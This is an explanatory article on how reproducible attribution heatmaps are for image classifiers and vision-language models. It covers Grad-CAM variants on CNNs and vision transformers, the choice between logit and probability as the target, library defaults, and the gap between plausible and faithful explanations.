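# Reproducibility and researcher degrees of freedom in attribution heatmaps for image models

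## What is an attribution heatmap, and what would it mean to reproduce one?

An attribution heatmap is a picture that gives each region of an input image a score for its contribution to one output of a model. It is also called a saliency map, sensitivity map or attribution map. Researchers usually overlay the scores on the image in colour, often red for high and blue for low, so a reader can see which parts of the image, according to the method, led the model to label it "dog".

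People mostly make heatmaps to find out whether a model bases its answers on sensible evidence. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in photographs from an image search engine. Their heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors turned out to be men and 93% of the nurses women. After the researchers added photographs of male nurses and female doctors, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

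That hoped-for use depends on the heatmap being a fact about the model, but a heatmap also depends on choices made by the person who produces it. Besides the model, image and class, that person must choose a method, where in the model to take numbers from, which quantity to differentiate and how to turn the result into colours. The heatmap's configuration is the full set of these choices, from the model checkpoint (the saved file of trained weights) to the colour scale.

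### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one number for each class it knows. These raw numbers are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the logit for class $c$ and $p_c$ is its probability. The heatmap can depend on which of the two is differentiated. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. So if the gradient target (the number being differentiated) is the probability of "dog", a region can get a high score because it is evidence against "cat".

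The convolutional neural network, or CNN, was the standard image classifier for years. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters over the output of the layer below and sets negative responses to zero, an operation called ReLU, $\max(x, 0)$. Some layers also keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. The responses of one filter across the whole image form a grid of numbers called a feature map, or channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found filters for corners and edges in the second layer of their network, for dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and for whole objects in the fifth. The grids get coarser in later layers. In VGG-16, the network in many of the examples below, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Heatmap methods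 often use this layer because each cell still corresponds to a region of the image. The fully connected layers after it combine information from all the regions.

A vision transformer (ViT) instead processes an image as a sequence of tokens. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches and turned each patch into a vector, called a patch token. A 224×224-pixel image with 16×16-pixel patches gives 196 patch tokens. They also added a learned vector that doesn't represent any patch, the [CLS] token. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step replaces every token's content with a weighted mixture of content from all the tokens, then a small network processes each token separately. Each attention step has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. ViT-Base has 12 layers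 with 12 heads each. After the last layer, the classifier computes the logits from the [CLS] token alone.

Each convolution in a CNN combines information from nearby positions. Attention in a ViT can move information between any two tokens from the first layer on, so after a few layers the vector at a patch's position may hold a good deal of information from elsewhere in the image.

### The main families of heatmap

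The oldest recipe here is the plain gradient. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the class score with respect to every pixel and kept the size of the result:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $k$ runs over its colour channels. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot.

Such maps tend to look like static because the gradient of a trained network varies sharply between almost identical images. SmoothGrad addresses this by averaging the maps computed from copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

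$$R_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R(x + g_n), \qquad g_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* repeats the inventors' advice to use about 50 noisy copies and a noise level of 10% to 20% of the pixel range. The map $R$ inside the average need not be a plain gradient, because averaging works with any gradient-based method, as *SmoothGrad* (2017) points out.

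Noise is a cosmetic problem compared with saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "feature absent", to the actual input:

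$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the function. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For images, the authors suggested an all-black baseline. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ then makes the score zero for every black pixel, however the model uses that pixel.

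Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position:

$$O(r) = p_c(x) - p_c(x \text{ with a grey square at } r)$$

When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not its ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), also works by altering the input. For an image, the usual procedure divides the picture into segments, switches random subsets of them off, and collects the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs,

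$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_k w_k z_k$$

with $z_k = 1$ if segment $k$ is on and 0 if it is off. The segments with the largest weights $w_k$ are the ones that get the colour.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM stops at an internal layer and never goes back to the pixels. On a CNN, following Selvaraju and colleagues, it goes like this:

1. Run the image through the network and take the logit $y_c$ of the class of interest.
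2. Differentiate $y_c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer.
3. Average each feature map's gradients over its $Z$ cells, which leaves one weight per map: $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial y_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the maps together.
5. Apply ReLU, so that negative totals become zero: $L = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$.
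6. Enlarge the coarse grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells.
7. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, colour them and lay them over the photograph.

A toy layer with two feature maps of four cells each is enough to see the arithmetic. Let the feature maps and their gradients $G^k$ be

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\; A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad G^1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2\\0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix},\; G^2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.1&-0.4\\-0.1&-0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

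The averages give weights of 0.3 and −0.2. The weighted sum is 1.2 and −0.6 in the top row, and 0.4 and −0.4 in the bottom row. ReLU sets both negative values to 0, and dividing by the maximum gives 1 at the top left, 0.33 at the bottom left and 0 in both positions on the right.

Several of these steps discard information. The averaging discards where in the grid the gradient was strong. ReLU discards evidence against the class, which Selvaraju and colleagues intended, because without it their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object. The rescaling discards magnitude, so the hottest spot is always 1, whether the sum there was 1.2 or 0.0012. The soft contours of a published Grad-CAM picture come from interpolating between the 196 cells that the network supplied.

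These methods can disagree badly. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a dog next to a book as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both marked the dog and some patches around the book, while Grad-CAM marked only the area of the book. One photograph doesn't show how common such disagreement is, but every method was working normally, and the chapter offers no way to decide between them.

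### Rerunning, rebuilding, replicating

A request to "reproduce" a heatmap can mean three different things, and a paper can satisfy one of them while failing the others.

Rerunning means obtaining the same picture from the same code, checkpoint and image. This is nearly trivial for the plain gradient and for Grad-CAM, apart from small numerical differences between machines. SmoothGrad and LIME draw random numbers, so someone has to save the random seed or take so many samples that it stops mattering. This is a practical concern with LIME, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the uncertainty that enters when the procedure fits its linear model. A successful rerun is weak evidence of anything else, because code with a bug can also produce the same picture again.

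Rebuilding a heatmap means producing it from the paper's description alone. Even when the description is careful, a reader can miss a necessary step. Each map in the figures of Simonyan and colleagues is the average of ten maps, computed by applying the formula above to ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image. The paper mentions this in a single sentence, and anyone who misses it and applies the formula only once will get a different picture.

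*Saliency Maps* describes Grad-CAM in two ways that do not match. The formula averages the gradients over the grid first, as in step 3, but the prose describes weighting each pixel of each feature map by its gradient, which is in effect another published method, HiResCAM. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, writes HiResCAM as $\text{ReLU}(\sum_k G^k \odot A^k)$, where $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell. On the toy numbers, following the prose would lower the bottom-left cell from 0.33 to about 0.13. Cai also shows that the two methods give the same result when the chosen layer feeds straight into an averaging layer, so a programmer who followed the prose and tested the code only on such a network would not notice the mistake.

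Display steps are even easier to overlook. Cai mentions normalising and enlarging once, calls them standard, and leaves them out of every later formula. He normalises before enlarging, while Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) enlarge first in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*. With bilinear interpolation the order makes only a slight difference, but that can stop two heatmaps from matching exactly.

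Replicating means reaching the same conclusion with new images or a retrained model. In the doctor and nurse case, new photographs should also show that the network relied on faces and hair, even though no new heatmap would match an old one pixel for pixel. Retraining is the harsher test. Sundararajan and colleagues note that training from different random starting points can produce different weights that compute the same function. They argue that the attributions should then be identical, a property they call implementation invariance. Gradients with respect to the pixels have this property, but methods that use values from an internal layer are not guaranteed to, because two networks can compute the same function through different layers.

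### Researcher degrees of freedom

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) calls this latitude "researcher degrees of freedom". In psychology, it includes deciding when to stop recruiting participants, which outcomes to report, which variables to control for and which observations to drop. Each decision can be defended on its own, but by choosing the options that favoured the result, Simmons and his colleagues obtained a statistically significant finding that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made students about a year and a half younger.

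Gelman and Loken point out in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that researcher degrees of freedom can be a problem even when a researcher runs only one analysis, in good faith, if they would have run a different one had the data come out differently.

For heatmaps, an analysis choice is any part of the configuration that two competent people could set differently. These choices include the layer, the gradient target, SmoothGrad's noise level, the baseline, the size and colour of the occluding square, the colour scale, and which images appear in the figure. A ViT adds more because, as Wall and colleagues explain, nothing inside it corresponds uniquely to a CNN's feature maps. A forking path can arise even when someone makes only one heatmap. Suppose they compute Grad-CAM at the last layer, see a blob on the dog and accept the result. Had the blob landed on the book, they would have suspected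 the layer and tried the one before it. They weren't searching for a favourable result, but the heatmap they reported still depended on how the first one looked.

The analogy with significance testing is imperfect because a heatmap has no error rate. A significance test has a nominal one, usually 5%, and researchers can calculate how much flexible analysis inflates it. For a heatmap, someone's sense that the picture looks right takes the place of a significant result, a standard that *Saliency Maps* mocks as "These explanations look about right, let's publish the paper already". Researchers who report a picture because it looked better than the alternatives they tried introduce selection bias.

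### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. For an image model, a plausible heatmap highlights what a person expects the model to use, while a faithful one highlights what the model does use. Selvaraju and colleagues defined faithfulness similarly, as the ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned.

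Suppose that nearly every photograph of a boat in a training set also shows water, and that the classifier has learned to recognise the water. A heatmap that colours the hull would be plausible but unfaithful. It would reassure the classifier's developers, who would then be surprised when the model missed a boat on a trailer. If the heatmap coloured the waves instead, it would be faithful, but there is a fair chance that the developers would think the heatmap method had malfunctioned. Their doubt would be reasonable, because Sundararajan and colleagues could find no experiment that reliably separated a model's errors from an attribution method's errors, which is why they turned to mathematical axioms. Later work on language models has not settled the matter. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem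 that researchers approach only through proxies.

Sometimes a direct test is available, though. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines an older type of classifier, built on Fisher vectors, that was good at recognising horses. Its heatmaps were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" decision considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". These interventions show, independently of the heatmap, that the classifier was using the tag.

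Early comparisons strongly favoured deep networks. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) concluded that they base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. Four years later, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their own deep network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges of images to make them square, as the network required. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. People had missed this when looking through heatmaps for all 20 classes in the dataset, and it was discovered only when a program sorted the heatmaps into clusters.

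## Why does "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" not name one heatmap?

On a CNN, "Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, for the logit of *dog*" is nearly a full set of instructions. A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so using Grad-CAM on it requires choosing another array to put into the formula and a way to turn the result back into a grid. Wall and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of these choices, without ranking them, to audit what published papers do.

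### Six places to take the numbers from

Call the array of tokens that enters a transformer block $X$, with one row per token. In ViT-B/16, which is ViT-Base with 16×16-pixel patches, $X$ has 197 rows (one for [CLS] and 196 for the patches) and 768 columns. The block then works in four steps:

1. The first layer normalisation, LN₁, shifts and scales each row so that its values have mean 0 and variance 1. It then multiplies each column by a learned number and adds another.
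2. In each of the 12 attention heads, learned matrices turn every normalised token into three vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. The dot products of one token's query with all the keys, divided by $\sqrt{64}$ and passed through softmax, give that token's attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The head's output for the token is the average of all the values under those weights.
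3. The block joins the outputs of the 12 heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix, $W_O$, and adds the result to $X$. The sum is $R$.
4. A second layer normalisation, LN₂, and a small network, the MLP, process each row of $R$ separately. The block adds the result to $R$ and passes the sum on.

In MMPretrain's open-source vision transformer, the whole block takes two lines of code, one for attention and one for the MLP, but Wall and colleagues find six arrays in it that could be used in place of a CNN's feature maps.

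| Name | What it is | Formula | Size in ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | tokens after the first normalisation | $\text{LN}_1(X)$ | 197 × 768 |
| F2 | attention weights | $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{64})$ | 197 × 197 per head |
| F3 | head outputs | $\text{F2} \cdot V$ | 197 × 64 per head |
| F4 | tokens after the second normalisation | $\text{LN}_2(R)$ | 197 × 768 |
| F5 | MLP output | $\text{MLP}(\text{F4})$ | 197 × 768 |
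| F6 | block output | $R + \text{F5}$ | 197 × 768 |

F1, F4, F5 and F6 are the closest to the original method, because each of the 768 columns can serve as a channel and each patch token as a cell of the grid. But they hold different things. For example, F5 has only what the MLP adds in this block, while F6 has the total of everything the blocks have added so far.

F2 contains the attention weights, which record how much of each token goes into each other token but not what any patch looks like. To make a heatmap from F2, people usually take the [CLS] row, which has one weight per patch, and treat the 12 heads as 12 channels. F3 contains the tokens after attention has mixed them, so a patch's row in F3 may consist largely of content from other patches.

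F1 is strictly free of relations between patches only in the first block, although Wall and colleagues describe it that way because it comes before the attention step. By the twelfth block, every token has already been through eleven rounds of attention, so choosing F1 avoids only the last round of mixing.

Besides these six candidates, the sum $R$ also has the right shape, but Wall and colleagues leave it out because they consider it more like an internal running total than an activation map. Published methods already differ in which array they use, even when their papers share the term "Grad-CAM". By Wall and colleagues' reading, Hao and colleagues' 2025 video classification method takes the MLP output (F5, or possibly F6, since the description fits both), while Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) take the [CLS] row of the last attention layer, which is closest to F2.

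### Getting back to a picture

The [CLS] token doesn't correspond to any part of the image, so code must drop its score before arranging the remaining 196 in a 14×14 grid, row by row, in the order the model split the image into patches. Code that drops the last token instead of the first also leaves 196 scores, so it runs without an error but places every score one patch to the right of where it belongs. Some models have more tokens to remove, such as DeiT, a ViT trained to imitate another network, which has a distillation token as well as [CLS].

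The weights are a larger source of variation. Grad-CAM needs one weight per channel, and there are two obvious ways to get it from the gradients of a token array $F$:

$$\alpha_k^{\text{patch}} = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=2}^{197} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial F_{i,k}}, \qquad \alpha_k^{\text{CLS}} = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial F_{1,k}}$$

Row 1 is the [CLS] token and rows 2 to 197 are the patches. One way to compute the channel weights is to average the gradients over the patches, as Grad-CAM does over positions in a CNN. The other is to use only the gradient at [CLS], which is reasonable because the classifier makes its prediction from that token. But this option then applies the weights to the patch tokens, which assumes that channel 300, say, means the same thing in the [CLS] vector as in a patch vector, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that.

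A toy image with four patches shows how much can depend on this. Suppose there are two channels, with activations

$$A^1 = (1, 0, 0, 0), \qquad A^2 = (0, 0, 0, 1)$$

so that channel 1 is active only in the top left patch and channel 2 only in the bottom right. Let the patch-average weights be 0.5 and 0.1. The patch scores are then

$$0.5\,(1,0,0,0) + 0.1\,(0,0,0,1) = (0.5,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.1)$$

and after rescaling the top left patch is at 1 and the bottom right at 0.2. Now let the [CLS] weights be 0.1 and 0.5. The scores become (0.1, 0, 0, 0.5), and the hottest patch is at the bottom right. The model, the image, the class, the layer and the representation are all the same. The numbers are invented, of course, and in a real network the two sets of weights might be close to each other.

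F2 and F3 have separate values for each head, so an implementation can either sum the heads and then apply ReLU, or apply ReLU to each head and then sum. Suppose two heads give one patch totals of 0.6 and −0.5, and give a second patch 0.2 and 0.2. Summing first gives the first patch 0.1 and the second 0.4. Applying ReLU first removes the −0.5, so the first patch gets 0.6 and becomes the hotter of the two. Before rescaling, applying ReLU first never gives a patch a lower score than summing first, because one head's negative total can no longer cancel another's positive total.

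Other methods average along a different axis. Xue and colleagues (2025) average the gradients over the embedding dimensions in a system for classifying lung nodules, which Wall and colleagues examine. This gives one weight per token, whereas Grad-CAM has one per channel.

Such choices are hard to write down exactly, even for people who set out to do it. For F3, Wall and colleagues first describe removing the [CLS] row and summing the weighted channels of each remaining row, which gives one score per patch. But a later formula appears to keep only the [CLS] row of F3, which has 64 numbers per head and no entry for any patch, so it can't be reshaped into a grid of patches.

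### 156 heatmaps of one terrier

In ViT-B/16, choosing among 12 layers, six representations and two weightings gives 144 possible heatmaps for one image and one class. Wall and colleagues also include the raw attention from [CLS] to the patches, averaged over the heads without gradients. This adds one map per layer, for a total of 156, which they describe as "well over 100".

Counting more choices would raise the total. Combining the heads before or after ReLU makes a second version of each of the 48 maps from F2 and F3, which brings the total to 204. Differentiating the probability instead of the logit would then add a second version of every map except the 12 raw-attention maps. But different configurations may produce the same picture, and if the maps from layers 7 and 8 look the same, it hardly matters which one a paper used.

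Wall and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for a photograph of a dog that the model correctly classified as a soft-coated wheaten terrier, using that class as the target. Some maps concentrate on the dog, while others highlight its surroundings. Some look almost inverted, with low values on the dog and high values on the background. The intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer, where some maps were nearly blank.

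This shows that the choice can matter a great deal, since a map of the dog and a map of everything except the dog would support opposite conclusions. It can't show how often the choice matters, because the comparison covered one model and one image and was made by eye, without measuring the distance between any two maps. Wall and colleagues say that the examples are not a benchmark. They also don't claim that any of the maps is the right one, so most of the strange-looking ones may come from configurations that a careful person would have rejected in advance.

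### Why the last block goes blank

At least some configurations can be ruled out with a pencil. Take the last block of a ViT that classifies from [CLS]. Its output is F6, and the logit depends on the first row of F6 and on no other. Because LN₂ and the MLP process each row separately, that first row is

$$\text{F6}_1 = R_1 + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}_2(R_1))$$

For a patch token $i$, the corresponding rows are $\text{F4}_i = \text{LN}_2(R_i)$, $\text{F5}_i = \text{MLP}(\text{F4}_i)$ and $\text{F6}_i = R_i + \text{F5}_i$. None of them appears in the expression for $\text{F6}_1$, so changing them can't change the logit:

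$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial \text{F4}_i} = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial \text{F5}_i} = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial \text{F6}_i} = 0 \qquad \text{for every patch } i$$

The patch-average weights are averages of these zeros, so the heatmap is blank. The same is true for the patch rows of F3, because a head's output for patch $i$ goes only into $R_i$.

F1 escapes because it comes before the attention step, the last point at which patches can influence [CLS]. Written out, the [CLS] row after attention is

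$$R_1 = X_1 + \sum_{h}\Big(\sum_{j} a^h_{1j}\, \text{F1}_j W_V^h\Big) W_O^h$$

where $a^h_{1j}$ is the attention weight from [CLS] to token $j$ in head $h$, $W_V^h$ is the matrix that makes the values, and $W_O^h$ is the part of $W_O$ that belongs to that head. Row $j$ of F1 enters directly through its value. It also enters through its key, which helps to determine $a^h_{1j}$. The gradient at a patch token is therefore not zero in general. In earlier blocks none of the six has this problem, since later attention steps still have to pick up the patch tokens.

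With [CLS] weights, the last block does produce a heatmap from F4, F5 or F6, which is arguably worse than a blank one. The weights are real gradients, but they multiply the activations of patch tokens that play no further part in the classification. Replacing all 196 patch rows of the last F6 with random numbers would turn the heatmap into noise without changing the logit.

The zeros also depend on the model classifying from [CLS]. Some ViTs classify from the average of the patch tokens instead. Every patch contributes equally to that average, so the patch gradients at the last F6 are all equal and usually not zero.

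Chefer, Gur and Wolf encountered the zeros when they tried to use Grad-CAM as a baseline for their own method. According to Wall and colleagues, they presented the last attention layer's [CLS] row as the best way they had found to apply Grad-CAM, with little formal justification. A later paper that uses their version as its "Grad-CAM" baseline is comparing its method with this practical fix.

### What the software does by default

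Most people use a library instead of deriving any of this. The best-known one is pytorch-grad-cam, whose ViT example sets the target layer to `model.blocks[-1].norm1`, which is F1 in the last block. The instructions suggest any layer before the final attention step, such as this one, because gradients at the last layer's patch tokens are zero.

The user also supplies a function that folds tokens into a grid. In *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, part of the library's online book, this function drops the first token, [CLS], and reshapes the rest. The library applies the function to the gradients as well as the activations, so [CLS] is removed before the averaging, and the user gets patch-average weights without having chosen them.

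Other packages follow the same convention. MMClassification's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization* uses `backbone.layers.11.ln1` in its ViT example, which is the same layer because numbering starts from 0. OneDL MMPretrain's *cam visualization*, a later version of that guide, gives the same advice. AiTLAS's *GradCam example*, from a toolbox for satellite images, also uses `blocks[-1].norm1` for ViT.

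This counts against the more alarming reading of the 156. If a paper gives no details, F1 in the last block with patch-average weights is a sensible first guess, but it is only a guess, and it stops working when the architecture changes. For Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image, the pytorch-grad-cam example again uses the first normalisation layer in the last block, but MMClassification uses a different one, `backbone.norm3`.

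Users can also easily change the defaults. If they pass pytorch-grad-cam a list of layers, it averages the layers' maps. The developers suggest this for people who aren't sure which layer will perform best, but they don't define "perform" there. OneDL MMPretrain has two smoothing switches meant "to improve visual effects". Both features are reasonable for exploring a model, but a published heatmap made with either one needs a caption that says so.

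### Logit or probability

So far the number being differentiated has been the logit $y_c$. Suppose it is the probability $p_c$ instead. The derivative of softmax with respect to logit $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial y_i} = p_c(\delta_{ic} - p_i)$$

where $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 if $i = c$ and 0 otherwise. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of logit $i$ with respect to some activation. By the chain rule, and because the probabilities add up to one,

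$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A} = p_c\Big(g_c - \sum_i p_i\, g_i\Big) = p_c \sum_{i \neq c} p_i\,(g_c - g_i)$$

Each term compares the target class with one competitor, and more likely competitors are weighted more heavily. Grad-CAM's averaging is linear, so the channel weights follow the same formula.

In the toy example with four patches, the weights for "dog" were 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose that "cat" is the only other class, that its weights are 0.6 and 0, and that both classes have a probability of one half. The weights for the probability of "dog" are then

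$$0.25 \times (0.5 - 0.6,\ 0.1 - 0) = (-0.025,\ 0.025)$$

ReLU removes the top left patch, so only the bottom right patch gets any colour. Channel 1 might represent fur. It raises the dog logit, so it dominates the logit heatmap, but it raises the cat logit even more, which makes "dog" less likely. For the same model, a researcher could sensibly use the logit heatmap to see what raises the score for "dog", or the probability heatmap to see what makes "dog" more likely than the alternatives.

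In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) generally favour using the gradient of the probability rather than that of the logit. Their main argument is that adding the same quantity $t$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if $t$ depends on the image. The gradients of the probabilities stay the same too, but each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of $t$. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so it is the same for every $t$. Two training runs could therefore produce models with identical probabilities around a given image but very different logit heatmaps.

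That seems a good argument if one takes the probabilities to be the model's real output. It doesn't show that such pairs of models are common, and Lerma and Lucas offer it as a possibility. They also make an exception for Grad-CAM, which they suggest may do better with logits. When the model is almost certain, $p_c$ is close to 1 and its gradient nearly vanishes. They suggest that methods that add up gradients along a path, such as Integrated Gradients, may do better with probabilities.

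For Grad-CAM, the problem is mostly numerical. If the gradient shrinks by a factor of a thousand everywhere, rescaling the heatmap to a maximum of 1 cancels that factor. The heatmap breaks down only when the numbers become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Until then, it still reflects the comparison with competing classes, however confident the model is.

Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability as a third target. In their example, the Grad-CAM maps for $p_c$ and $\log p_c$ were almost impossible to tell apart, because the gradient of $\log p_c$ is the gradient of $p_c$ divided by $p_c$, which is constant for any one image, and rescaling removes constant factors. For their own path-based method, the two targets gave visibly different maps, since $p_c$ changes along the path. Whether this choice needs to be reported therefore depends on the method.

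The original Grad-CAM uses the logit as its target, but Lerma and Lucas found implementations that use the probability. People call both versions Grad-CAM. Cai finds limitations in both targets and proposes another.

The difference can be large on real images. Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, gets its weights from the model's scores for masked copies of the image instead of from gradients. *Score-CAM* (2019) gives an example with a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The map for "cat" highlights both animals when the weights are logits but only the cat when they are probabilities, even though the model gives "dog" a higher probability.

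### When the list of classes is up to the user

CLIP makes the choice of target more consequential. It is a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, with one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for a text. To use it as a classifier, one writes down a list of class names and sees which text vector is closest to the image vector. *Foundation Model Assisted Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) gives the logit as

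$$Y = \frac{\cos(f_I, f_T)}{\tau}$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the vectors for the image and the text, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature.

In *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) used Grad-CAM on CLIP to cut objects out of photographs. With the logit as target, their maps for "boat" spilled into the water and their maps for "train" into the railway, so they switched the target to the probability. They also added background words to the list of classes so that background regions would count against the object.

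On the training images of PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of labelled photographs, the logit target scored a mean intersection over union of 49.4%. This measure divides the area shared by the heatmap's region and a hand-drawn outline by the area covered by either, then averages over classes. The probability target scored 53.3% with the dataset's 20 classes, and 58.6% once the background words were on the list. The score for "train" went from 43.8% to 57.5%, and "boat" gained 22.8 percentage points.

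These are big improvements for segmenting boats. They are harder to interpret as evidence about CLIP, because the score measures agreement with a person's outline of the object, which is a test of plausibility. If CLIP does recognise boats partly by the water, the logit map was the more faithful one.

With the probability target, adding the background word "water" to the list changes the heatmap for "boat", even though the image and model stay the same. With the logit target, the other words in the list have no effect. The temperature $\tau$ also affects only the probability heatmap. It multiplies every logit gradient by $1/\tau$, which rescaling cancels, but it also determines how the probability is spread over the competing words.

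Researchers also choose how to word the class name. Lin and colleagues tried 20 phrasings and, by what they call trial and error, settled on "a clean origami" followed by the name of the class. Replacing "person" with a phrase that included "person with clothes" and some synonyms raised the score for that class from 43.6% to 51.6%. They report this openly as tuning for a segmentation system. The same tuning would be more questionable in a paper that presented the resulting heatmap as an explanation of how CLIP recognizes people.

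The largest effect came from an easily missed detail, how the image vector was computed. CLIP's ViT normally takes it from [CLS], but Lin and colleagues averaged the patch tokens instead, and this change alone raised the result from 43.8% to 58.6%. Both versions used the same representation, the feature map just before the last self-attention step, which Wall and colleagues identify as F1. Averaging changed the score and therefore the gradients, so the better-looking heatmap is for a score that CLIP doesn't ordinarily produce.

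### Which word, which layer

CLIP keeps image and text apart until the final comparison. Other vision-language models mix them earlier through cross-attention, where the queries come from the words of a text and the keys and values come from the image patches. Each head's attention matrix has one row per word and one column per patch, and each row shows how much each patch contributes to that word's new content.

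This rules out most of the taxonomy. After the attention step, the arrays in a cross-attention block have a row for each word and none for the patches, so F3 to F6 can't become a picture of the image. Wall and colleagues are left with two options, the normalised image tokens on their way in and the attention matrix itself. But the matrix brings a new choice, because every word has its own row. For word $j$ and patch $i$, with $A^h$ as the attention matrix of head $h$, the heatmap is

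$$L_{j,i} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{h,j}\, A^h_{j,i}\Big), \qquad \alpha_{h,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h_{j,i}}$$

where $N$ is the number of patches. The target $y$ is no longer a class logit. In a model that judges whether a caption fits an image, it can be the logit for "match".

Wall and colleagues tried this on BLIP, a model of that kind, with a photograph and the caption "A dog on a white bed". They used the logit for a match as the target and made a separate heatmap for every word at every cross-attention layer. The maps differed between words, as one would hope, but they also differed between layers. They were more localised in the middle of the network and more diffuse towards the end, and in the late layers the maps for ordinary words could vanish.

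The vanishing has the same cause as the blank maps in ViT-B/16. If the model computes its verdict from a [CLS] token at the start of the text, the other words have no way to influence the verdict after the last step that mixes words together. One remedy is to take the weights from the [CLS] row of the matrix and apply them to the row of the chosen word:

$$\hat{L}_{j,i} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{h,\text{CLS}}\, A^h_{j,i}\Big)$$

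That restores a heatmap, but it combines gradients from one token with activations from another, as with the [CLS] weights in the last block of a ViT. At the last layer, the chosen word's row has no effect on the model's output.

The heatmap for "dog" is also easy to misread. The target is the match between the image and the whole caption, so the map concerns the role of "dog" in matching the image to "A dog on a white bed". A different caption with the same word could give a different map. The heatmap therefore isn't equivalent to one for the class "dog" in an ordinary classifier, even if both highlight the same animal.

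ALBEF, an earlier vision-language model by Li and colleagues (2021), comes with two official Grad-CAM recipes. One uses the similarity between image and text as the target and takes self-attention from the last layer of the image network. The other uses the matching score and takes cross-attention from the third layer of the network that combines image and text. Wall and colleagues report that ALBEF's developers found the second recipe located objects more finely. The second recipe averages the maps over all the words as well as the heads, so each caption gets a single heatmap and no one has to choose a word.

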